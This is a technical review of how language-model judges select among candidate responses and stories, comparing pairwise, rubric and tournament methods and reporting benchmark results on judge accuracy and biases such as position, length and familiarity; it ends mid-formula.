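A judge that compares two texts doesn't need a consistent scale. In Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiments, a model trained on pairwise verdicts beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons, against 55.7% for one trained on absolute scores. On HealthBench, the improvements were much closer, at 14.6% for pairwise verdicts and 13.4% for absolute scores. The team attributes this to the fact that a judge can often check a health criterion in a single response, such as whether it lists a treatment's side effects, while whether a story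 has a clear plot is more a matter of degree. These are training results, but JETTS also found that comparing pairs of finished responses usually worked better than rating them.

Sixteen stories make 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Some judge models favour the first or the second text they read, so it is safer to run each pair in both orders, which takes 240 calls. If the verdict changes with the order, each story can get half a win.

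A knockout among 16 stories needs only 15 matches, because every match eliminates one story, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best story. If the judge picks the better story in any match 70% of the time, the best story survives all four rounds with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Taking the majority of three independent verdicts per match raises this to 38% and takes 45 calls. Real judges should be right more often when the best story faces a weak one, but their repeated verdicts are not fully independent.

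When all pairs are compared, a single wrong judgment matters less. With the same judge, which picks the better story 70% of the time, the best story wins 10.5 of its 15 comparisons on average, the second best 10.1 and the worst 4.5, so the program will often return a runner-up but rarely a bad story.

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called a pivot tournament. The program arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours, so that each appears once in first position and once in second. The k candidates with the best results become pivots. The program then compares the pivots with one another and with every other candidate. It returns the candidate with the highest average result. For N candidates, this takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, or 58 when N = 16 and k = 3. On pools of 20 attempts at coding tasks,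 the method beat an earlier ranking method that used more comparisons.

The format that needs the least compute puts all the candidates in one prompt. In Khairi and colleagues' version, the judge writes a checklist for the request, checks every candidate against it, and picks the best, all in one call. They tested it on open-ended requests in seven languages, choosing among five responses from each of two 8-billion-parameter models. The judge was Cohere's Command A, with 111 billion parameters, and GPT-4o graded the results.

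| Selection method | Calls for 5 candidates | Gain in English | Gain in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, single ratings | 5 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| One pass with a checklist | 1 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Pairwise comparison with extra responses | 40 | 12.8 | 12.5 |

The gains are in percentage points of win rate over a greedy response. The last method compares each candidate with the others and with three additional responses in another language. Making forty calls instead of one barely increased the gain in this test. When GPT-4o instead compared the selected responses with those of Google's stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gains in languages other than English were 5.0 points for the one-pass method, 6.4 for the reward model and 6.8 for the pairwise method.

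Command A also selected well among its own responses, where the judge was no larger than the writer. The one-pass method gained 9.0 points over a single response, and the reward model gained 4.5. This is further evidence that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

Five chatbot responses fit easily in one prompt. Sixteen stories totaling 19,200 words also fit, but the judge would have to compare them without mixing them up. Chen and colleagues' one-call consensus method became less accurate when the pool grew from eight to sixteen mathematics solutions, even though those are much shorter than stories.

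### Scoring against a rubric

To score a response against a weighted rubric, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use this formula:

r = Σₖ wₖzₖ / Σₖ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights, so a response that does everything the rubric asks and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

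In an invented example, someone asks how to tell their employer about an illness. The rubric gives 5 points for explaining what the employer may legally ask, 3 for mentioning adjustments at work and 2 for suggesting a first step. It deducts 4 points for advising them to lie. A response that explains the law and suggests a first step scores 7/10 = 0.7. If it also advises lying, it scores (7 − 4)/10 = 0.3.

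The scores depend heavily on the weights. With these weights, a response that covers only the law scores the same as one that covers adjustments and a first step. The second response would be more useful to someone who already knows the law, but the judge can't correct for that if it only marks which criteria each response meets.

True-or-false criteria also allow few distinct scores. Five equally weighted criteria allow six, so a pool of 16 candidates must contain ties. If several candidates tie for first place, the program needs another rule to choose among them, such as comparing them in pairs.

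### Ties and finer score scales

Kwok and colleagues found that a judge printing whole-number scores gave two attempts the same score in 26.7% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents.

Their remedy uses information that the printed score discards. Before a judge prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The program can read these probabilities and calculate the expected score:

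expected score = Σ (score × its probability)

Suppose a judge gives one story a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. If the program takes the most probable score, both stories get 7. Their expected scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

The team illustrates the effect by judging one pair of attempts 100 times, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

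| Scoring method | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed score, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The improvement from 12 to 77 overstates the benefit for selection. Breaking the 88 ties at random would already give 56 correct choices on average, so the finer scores add about 21. Whenever the printed scores differed, the right attempt had the higher score. A program could therefore use the printed scores when they differ and make extra calls only for ties, although one pair is too little evidence for a general rule.

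On a larger sample from Terminal-Bench, using 20 score levels instead of one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. The average score gap between right and wrong attempts rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 standard deviations, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties. The method is easiest to use when the judge's token probabilities are available, but the team also describes a two-stage workaround for when they aren't.

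### Repeating and splitting the judgement

A program can also run the judge several times and average the scores. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues raised accuracy from 74.7% with one judgement to about 77.5% with sixteen. Averaging reduces random error but not the error that the judge repeats every time. Suppose the repeated error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the random error has one of 1.0. The standard deviation of the total error is then 1.28 points with one judgement, 0.94 with four and 0.84 with sixteen, and more judgements cannot bring it below 0.8.

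Running a judge repeatedly is useful only if its verdicts can vary. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that an ordinary reward model always gives the same text the same score. At DeepSeek, they instead trained a 27-billion-parameter judge that, in each pass, drafts principles for the request, writes a critique of the responses based on those principles, and then scores each response from 1 to 10.

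The program runs the judge model several times, shuffling the responses each time, and adds up the scores. Eight passes give totals from 8 to 80, so responses that tie in one pass are less likely to tie overall. Each pass can also judge the responses by different principles. Some passes produce poor principles, so the team trained a second model to recognise sound critiques and guide the vote. Liu and colleagues report that running more passes could improve judging more than using a larger model.

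Another source of error is that a judge asked whether a whole attempt is correct may base its verdict on whichever feature stands out most. Splitting the criteria addresses this. Kwok and colleagues asked the judge separately whether an attempt met the specification, whether its output had the right format and whether its logs were free of errors. Each question alone gave an accuracy of 75.2 to 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

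Motwani and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for judging one criterion at a time. An overall verdict that combines K equally weighted criteria carries about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a direct comparison on that criterion, or about 1/169 with their 13 criteria. This is a strong argument in training, where the model has to learn which aspect of its writing to improve.

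The argument is weaker for selection, which depends only on overall quality. Under the same assumptions, 13 comparisons on single criteria give about as much information about the overall difference between two similar stories as 13 repeated overall comparisons. Splitting helps selection only if the narrower questions are easier to answer, or if the judge's mistakes on them are less correlated. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of coding tasks. In fiction, a judge could rate plot, voice and dialogue separately and still miss that the plot needs a plain voice.

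Combining these methods multiplies the number of judgements needed. Kwok and colleagues' standard settings use eight repetitions and three criteria, or 24 judgements per comparison. Choosing among 16 candidates with their 58-comparison tournament would take 1,392 judgements. In their main coding test, with five attempts per task by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the method recovered a little over a third of the possible gain. Their other tests cover software repairs, robot videos and medical records, where success or progress is much better defined than in writing.

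### How the wording of the request affects training

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of asking a judge to apply a rubric to answers to open-ended questions in medicine and science. They varied whether the judge's verdict was true-or-false or a rating from 0 to 10; whether the judge wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all; and whether it assessed one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once.

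They tested these choices by training models rather than by using a judge to select answers. The training method, GRPO, samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained two Qwen models, each with under 2 billion parameters, using either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the judge. The larger gpt-oss-120b then graded the trained models on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons for each choice.

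The team also measured the judges' "accuracy" directly, as their agreement with the combined verdicts of three stronger models (gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2).

| Choice | Effect on the trained models | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 rating instead of true or false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the small judge, lower in 4 of 4 with gpt-oss-20b |
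| Critique after the verdict | Best of the three orders in 12 of 16 | Highest in 5 of 8 settings |
| Whole rubric in one call | Better in 6 of 16 | Lower in 7 of 8 settings |

The overall evidence for ratings is weak, since a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. But with gpt-oss-20b as judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Most of these improvements were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589. Ratings also produced fewer tied responses in every setting. Ties matter because GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so a group whose responses all get the same score provides no training signal.

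Zhang and colleagues conclude that better judgements don't always produce better models, because training on ratings by gpt-oss-20b produced better models even though the ratings were less accurate. But the two accuracy figures measure different things. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% right. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the less accurate judge produced better models.

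The result for critiques is stronger but harder to explain. The team suggests that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the critique leads it to a worse verdict. This could explain why a critique after the verdict works better than one before it, but not why it also works better than no critique, because a critique can't change a verdict already given. That second difference may come from the changed instructions or from chance. Fewer ties can't explain the result, since putting the critique first produced the fewest ties in six of the eight settings.

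Grading the whole rubric in one call saves money, but it made the small judge mark more criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. On science questions, the share of tied response pairs rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one trained model and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. The larger judge was affected much less.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model. Ratings did better than true-or-false verdicts on three of four test sets. Putting the critique after the verdict also did better than putting it before on three of the four. Batching did better on two and worse on two.

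These findings may not apply to best-of-N. Ties anywhere in a group weaken the training signal, but they affect selection only when candidates tie for first place. Selection also depends on how well the judge separates the strongest candidates, and a judge can do this poorly even when its average accuracy over all responses is high.

### The same approach at answer time

Zhang and colleagues then left the models' weights unchanged and used judges to search for better answers. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B answer 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. The judges were gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As before, gpt-oss-120b graded the final answers, this time rating every rubric criterion from 0 to 10 and combining the ratings using the rubric's weights.

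For best-of-N, the judge read one answer and the full rubric and returned a single score from 0 to 100, with no critique. The training experiments had not used this protocol, and assessing the whole rubric in one call had generally made training worse. Selection still beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and N. The mean gain was 7.8 points out of 100 with four candidates and 17.2 points with forty. The average candidate was about as good as a single answer at every N, so the gain came from the judge's choices.

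For revision, the judge read an answer and the rubric and chose one to three improvements from a list of eight, such as checking facts or covering every part of the question. In a second call, without the rubric, it turned these into specific feedback. The original model then rewrote its answer once. Scores rose by 1.1 to 22.8 points across all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and always rose more with the Qwen3 judge than with gpt-oss-20b. Both judges were much larger than the models that wrote the answers, so some of the gain may come from facts or reasoning that the judge supplied.

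Beam search gave mixed results. Each step added one line, and the judge estimated how likely each draft was to become a good answer. After at most 30 steps, the judge chose among the finished answers using the same scoring prompt as in best-of-N.

| Model and subject | Judge | Single answer | 4 drafts, keep 1 | 8 drafts, keep 2 | 20 drafts, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | gpt-oss-20b | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
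| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | Qwen3-30B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | gpt-oss-20b | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | Qwen3-30B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | gpt-oss-20b | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | Qwen3-30B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | gpt-oss-20b | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
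| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

On science questions, Llama did worse with beam search than with a single answer at every budget. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the smallest search lowered Llama's science score by 14.6 points and also made its medical answers worse. But the same judges improved Llama's science answers when they chose among complete ones, so the problem is probably in rating and discarding partial answers. The largest beam search also requires up to 600 ratings of partial drafts per question, while choosing the best of forty complete answers requires 40.

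### Users without a rubric

According to the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper, the judge that selected the best-of-N answer saw the full rubric for each question, and the final grader scored that answer on the same rubric. This changes how to read the best-of-N gains, because the judge chose answers by the criteria used to grade them. The models that wrote the answers never saw the rubric. The judge also had the rubric when it rated partial answers in beam search and when it chose improvements for revision.

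A rubric written for one question can contain part of the answer. For example, one criterion in the judges' instructions is that the response should state that iron supplements can upset the stomach. A judge given that criterion can reward the right response without knowing anything about iron supplements. The rubric then works somewhat like an answer key. Hariri and colleagues found that a small verifier with an answer key ranked mathematics answers better than a much larger model without one.

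The gains of 7.8 and 17.2 points therefore apply to someone who already has detailed criteria for each question, such as a hospital with a written standard for answering common enquiries. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no such criteria, so their judge would have to work from the question alone. Best-of-N might still help them, but the study did not test that case.

One option is to have a model write the criteria. Khairi and colleagues did this in their one-pass method, and found that the checklist improved on a plainer prompt, especially for open-ended tasks and languages other than English. Liu and colleagues had more mixed results when judges wrote their own principles before scoring. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response:

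| Judge and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat responses | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat responses | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o, instruction following | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction following | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Only the weaker judge improved when it wrote its own principles, and only on one test. The filtered principles helped in every comparison, but the team had kept only those that led GPT-4o to the verdict already known to be correct. A user without a rubric has no known verdicts, so they can't filter principles this way.

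A judge can also use one general list of criteria for every question. Motwani and colleagues used such a list in their HealthBench training, comparing responses in pairs and introducing the criteria one at a time. Their method brought a slightly larger improvement than rubrics specific to each question, which brought 13.5%. However, they derived the list partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so it already reflected what the benchmark rewards.

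For fiction, their 13 criteria include a coherent plot, believable motives, natural dialogue and originality. A user could give this list to a judge for almost any story request. The list contains no reference answer, but it does favor some styles over others. Because the criteria also include emotional resonance and an engaging opening, a deliberately cold story that starts slowly would lose points even if the user had asked for one. The user can avoid this by editing the list to fit the request before the judge reads any stories.

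## How often the judge is wrong about writing

A judge with good criteria can still disagree with readers. Researchers measure a judge's *accuracy* by showing it pairs of texts that people have already ranked and calculating how often it picks the one people preferred, where guessing gives 50%.

If scores and quality both follow bell curves and the pairs are random, accuracy depends on r, the correlation between the two:

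accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A judge that is right 73% of the time then has a correlation of 0.66 with quality, and using it to pick the best of ten candidates raises quality by about 1.0 standard deviation. For a judge that is right 54% of the time, the correlation is 0.13 and the gain is 0.19 standard deviations. Most benchmarks leave out pairs that are close in quality, so their accuracies overstate how well a judge would do on ordinary candidates.

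### Stories from Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its pairs from a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt and readers vote on them. The test set has 2,480 pairs drawn from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words. The team dropped pairs with similar vote counts and kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later, so that the winner had not had more time to collect votes.

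| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the forum's votes | 78% |
| Model trained to name the winner directly | 78% |
| Model trained to write reasons, then name the winner | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58% |

The trained models learned from another 43,827 pairs and have at most 12 billion parameters. The prompted judges had no such training.

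Fein and colleagues also tested the reward model as it would be used in a search. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Forty-six paid readers then compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories, with 10 to 13 readers per pair, and chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The preprint, *LitBench* (2025), reported the result as 57% to 41% and said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge on the Reddit pairs, performed at chance on the new stories.

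The 56.4% overstates what a user would gain from a search, because it compares the highest-scoring of 64 stories with the lowest, and a user who didn't search would get a typical story. In a pool of 64, the highest score is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the lowest about 2.3 below, so the top story is half as far from a typical one as from the bottom one. If readers' preferences follow the scores, halving the gap reduces the 56.4% to about 53%, which is 3 points above chance.

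Even the 56.4% is uncertain. With one pair per prompt, the readers made about 460 choices, but on only 40 pairs. If readers' preferences vary by 20 percentage points from pair to pair, the standard error is nearly 4 points, and the result is less than two standard errors from chance. If each ranking mixed stories from both models, some of the difference may also reflect which model wrote the story.

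### Texts without obvious faults

A judge can score well on many benchmarks by spotting errors. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in genres from poetry and fiction to advertising and product manuals. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt.

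Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly.

| Scorer | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
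| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, gives only a score | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, gives only a score | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The four reward models that give only a score averaged 52.7% across both languages, and the 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The reward-model average may be unreliable because one of the four models is designed for mathematics, and its English results match those of a much larger model in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

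OpenAI's o3 did worse than guessing on the Chinese pairs, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Unless the error count includes unreadable answers, o3 tended to prefer the text that the annotators had rated lower. A judge with that preference would choose worse stories for those annotators than random selection would.

Ying and colleagues also report large differences in accuracy between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry but 34.8% on English scripts. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 25 and 23 pairs, and a judge with a true accuracy of 55% could easily score between 35% and 75% on 23 pairs. Chance can't explain all of the differences, though, because nearly all the prompted judges did badly on the same scripts.

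### Whether a judge should reason first

In LitBench, accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when the judge wrote out its reasons. The most accurate scorer in WritingPreferenceBench (81.8%) does reason before it answers, but the two results come from very different comparisons.

Fein and colleagues trained their models on the same pairs with and without reasons, so their test is more controlled. However, they trained the model to copy reasons written by GPT-4.1, which matched the Reddit readers only 70% of the time, and the model may have picked up GPT-4.1's mistakes too. The result is stronger evidence against copying reasons than against reasoning in general. The prompted judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which matched the readers 73% of the time, also wrote explanations before answering.

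The three reward models in WritingPreferenceBench that reason before judging also differ from the others in their training data and methods. Their English scores range from 56.8% to 81.8%, so reasoning alone can't explain the highest score. Among the prompted judges, models built for reasoning had no advantage.

The way the human labels were produced may also affect how often the judge agrees with them. The annotators in WritingPreferenceBench had learned to apply a written scoring guide. A judge that works through criteria might match their labels more easily than it could predict forum votes, since voters may favor a clever punchline.

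The cleanest comparison uses one model with its reasoning phase on and off. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B on a sample from WritingPreferenceBench. Accuracy was 63.9% with reasoning and 61.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance at this sample size.

### Newer judges and the order of the texts

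That test is part of LongJudgeBench, a collection of 1,944 judging tasks that also covers research reports, scientific surveys and medical reviews. The creative-writing part has 526 comparisons, which is consistent with 263 pairs, each shown in both orders. It reuses human labels from WritingPreferenceBench and tests newer judges against them.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often a judge's verdict reversed when they swapped the two texts. A judge that reverses is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is always 50%. Removing them from the overall accuracy gives the last column of this table:

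| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy | Verdicts that reverse | Accuracy when the verdict holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
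| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55.4% |

A stronger general model is not always a better judge of writing. GPT-5.2 was barely more accurate than guessing, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, did best. A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but did not help the other seven judges. The benchmark doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict but was right little more than half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs but was right on 72% of those where its verdict stayed the same. That figure comes from about 100 pairs, so its standard error is 4 to 5 points.

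When all candidates come from one model, *position bias* makes the judge's choices less informative but does not favour bad stories, because the program decides arbitrarily which story appears first. A judge that always chose the first story would in effect pick at random. Judging each pair in both orders and splitting the win when the verdict reverses removes this noise and shows how much information the judge provides. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, more than half of the comparisons would end in a tie.

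### Familiar writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Researchers measure it by comparing the judge's scores for its own texts with its scores for other authors' texts of similar quality. If one model wrote every candidate, self-preference mostly cancels out because they all get about the same bonus. It matters when a program pools stories from several models, or when a model grades its own stories against human ones.

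A judge's preference for familiar text could still distort selection when one model wrote all the candidates. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that judges rate text higher than people do when the text is easy for the judge to predict, whoever wrote it. Some candidates are more predictable than others, so a judge with this *familiarity bias* would tend to choose the most conventional story.

Developers' training might create this bias, since it also makes models write more predictably. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. Seven versions of these models each wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. They measured a story's predictability as the average probability a base model gave to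 each next token in the story.

Training made the models' stories more predictable but barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. As measured by the other family's base model, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7 to 9% less surprising than the base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24 to 25% less surprising. When judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

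This is reassuring, but it covers only small models and ten prompts. The stories in each pair also came from different training stages, so the design can't distinguish a preference for predictability from other reactions to trained writing.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build better pairs, in which both stories came from one model and were equally good, but found it hard. Raising Zephyr's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made its stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs. They then read four of the pairs blind and preferred the story written at 1.0 every time. A judge that marks down an unpredictable story may therefore be marking down incoherence. Asking Zephyr for a response with a probability below 10%, a prompt much like those in verbalized sampling, did not make its stories less predictable.

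The study also found that the wording of the question affected the judges' accuracy. In a basic check, each judge compared a story with the same words in random order. When asked which text was better, all seven judges chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was *more creative*, the two base models still passed, but all five trained versions failed, and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Even when asked which story was better, the judges were right only 50 to 70% of the time if one of the two stories answered a different prompt.

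Larger judges may not have these faults, but the check is easy to repeat. Before using a judge to choose between candidates of similar quality, a program can scramble a few candidates, or swap in stories written for other prompts, and test whether the judge ranks them lower.

### Length

Shuffling the order of the candidates doesn't correct a bias toward longer ones. In Fein and colleagues' Reddit data, the longer story won 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs without this balancing strongly preferred the longer story and levelled off at 70% accuracy on the balanced test. The same model did better when trained on the 43,827 balanced pairs.

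Balancing a benchmark for length assumes that length isn't part of quality. Some readers may prefer longer stories, and a judge that accounts for this preference gets no credit for it on a balanced benchmark.

The direction of length bias also varies between judges. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's analysis, doubling a story's length raised the final Zephyr judge's chance of calling it better by about 12 percentage points and lowered the final OLMo-2 judge's by about 11. Penalising long stories would reduce the Zephyr judge's bias but worsen the OLMo-2 judge's. It is safer to measure each judge's length preference on a few hundred pairs and correct for that.

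Giving every candidate the same target length is simpler still. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that models with no length limit wrote sections of academic papers up to two or three times as long as the originals, and tended to score higher because of it. The team then asked for sections within about 15% of the original length. A program can discard candidates that miss such a target, which leaves a smaller pool.

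### Machine prose and human prose

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a judge's creativity ratings with those of 115 people, using 100 human-written stories and 100 stories from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People rated the two groups similarly, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the machine ones. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every machine story a 5.

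The paper calls this self-preference, although Llama wrote none of the stories. The judge seems to favour machine prose in general, so a judge from another model family would not necessarily avoid the problem. For search, the uniform scores matter more than the bias, because if every candidate gets 5 out of 5, choosing the highest-rated one is the same as choosing at random. The obvious remedy is to compare stories in pairs or use a finer scale.

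The judge did distinguish between the human-written stories, but its rankings were only loosely related to people's. The rank correlation was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Tutone and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on surface features such as the amount of detail.

Li and colleagues found a similar preference in much newer models. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from well-written academic papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models compared each replacement with the original, seeing the pair in both orders. They preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

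Li and colleagues count these verdicts as errors because they assume the expert-written originals are better. That is reasonable for carefully chosen papers, but no human readers compared the sections in this test, so some of the replacements may have been better.

### Coverage mistaken for quality

The judges did even worse with a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, scoring the machine-written section above the original every time. Each rubric listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so sections that summarised the whole paper scored well, even though a human author had deliberately left most of that material out.

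This is one form of the bias that researchers call *style over substance*, in which a judge rewards an answer for looking good. In a LongJudgeBench example from open-ended question answering, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. One answer ran to about 12,000 tokens, explained the software's commands at length, and spent only a few sentences on the orientation. The Qwen3-Max judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

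Candidates from one model tend to share a style, so they will differ less in polish than texts by different authors do. Their coverage can still vary a lot. In a pool of answers to the catalyst question, such a judge might pick the one that mentions the most software.

To correct for this, Li and colleagues developed *expert-aligned rubrics*. One model writes a rubric for judging the missing section, and a judge uses it to score both the original and a machine-written replacement. Another model, the optimiser, is given the cases where the replacement scored higher and revises the instructions for writing rubrics so that the expert writing scores higher instead. They repeated this for several rounds, using 8 papers to revise the instructions and 5 others to test them.

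On the test papers, the originals initially scored 4.2 points below the machine-written sections, but scored 2.8 points above them under the new rubrics. These rubrics gave more credit for being selective about what to include.

A method that rewards any difference between human and machine writing could learn only to recognise human authors, which wouldn't help it choose among candidates all written by one machine. Humans led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium ones and 0.37 for poor ones, which suggests that the rubrics capture more than authorship.

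The best evidence from readers concerns training. Li and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model against these rubrics, then compared its writing with the original model's without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on story continuations. The tests were small and run by the people who built the method, but the margins are large. The tests don't show how well the rubrics would pick the best of ten drafts from one model.

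The results also depend on which judge applies the rubric. Even with the story rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B rated the machine's continuations 0.55 points above those of established authors, while stronger judges preferred the authors' continuations.

### When readers disagree

Readers disagree about which story is better, so a judge that disagrees with one reader isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first story in every pair. A perfect judge of majority taste would always choose that story and still disagree with a randomly chosen reader 30% of the time. Two random readers would agree only 58% of the time. If the benchmark used the majority vote of three readers, the perfect judge would still score only 78%, because by chance most of the three would sometimes prefer the less popular story.

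The 56.4% in the LitBench reader test could therefore mean different things. If readers split about 56 to 44 on every pair, the reward model always picked the more popular story, but readers barely preferred it, and a better judge would not help. If readers split 80 to 20 on every pair, the model picked the more popular story in only about 61% of pairs, and a better judge would help.

Noisy ratings also lower a judge's measured correlation with readers. Tutone and colleagues had about 2.2 ratings per story. If two readers' ratings typically correlate at 0.3, a judge that perfectly matched the average of a very large group of readers would correlate at only 0.68 with the average of two ratings. The low correlations in this study are therefore partly due to noisy ratings, although noise can't explain the correlation of 0.01 for surprise.

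Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of these disagreements in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly from general chat data, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attributes. That figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and counts only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Agreement was lower on some of the attributes that mattered most, such as factual accuracy, at 64.2%.

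In a small test, people also agreed less often on the overall winner than on single attributes. Seven raters compared 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them. Two raters agreed on the overall winner 57.6% of the time and on single attributes 92.8% of the time.

Cao and colleagues conclude that judges often see the same differences but weigh them differently. They model a judge's choice as

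P(first response wins) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

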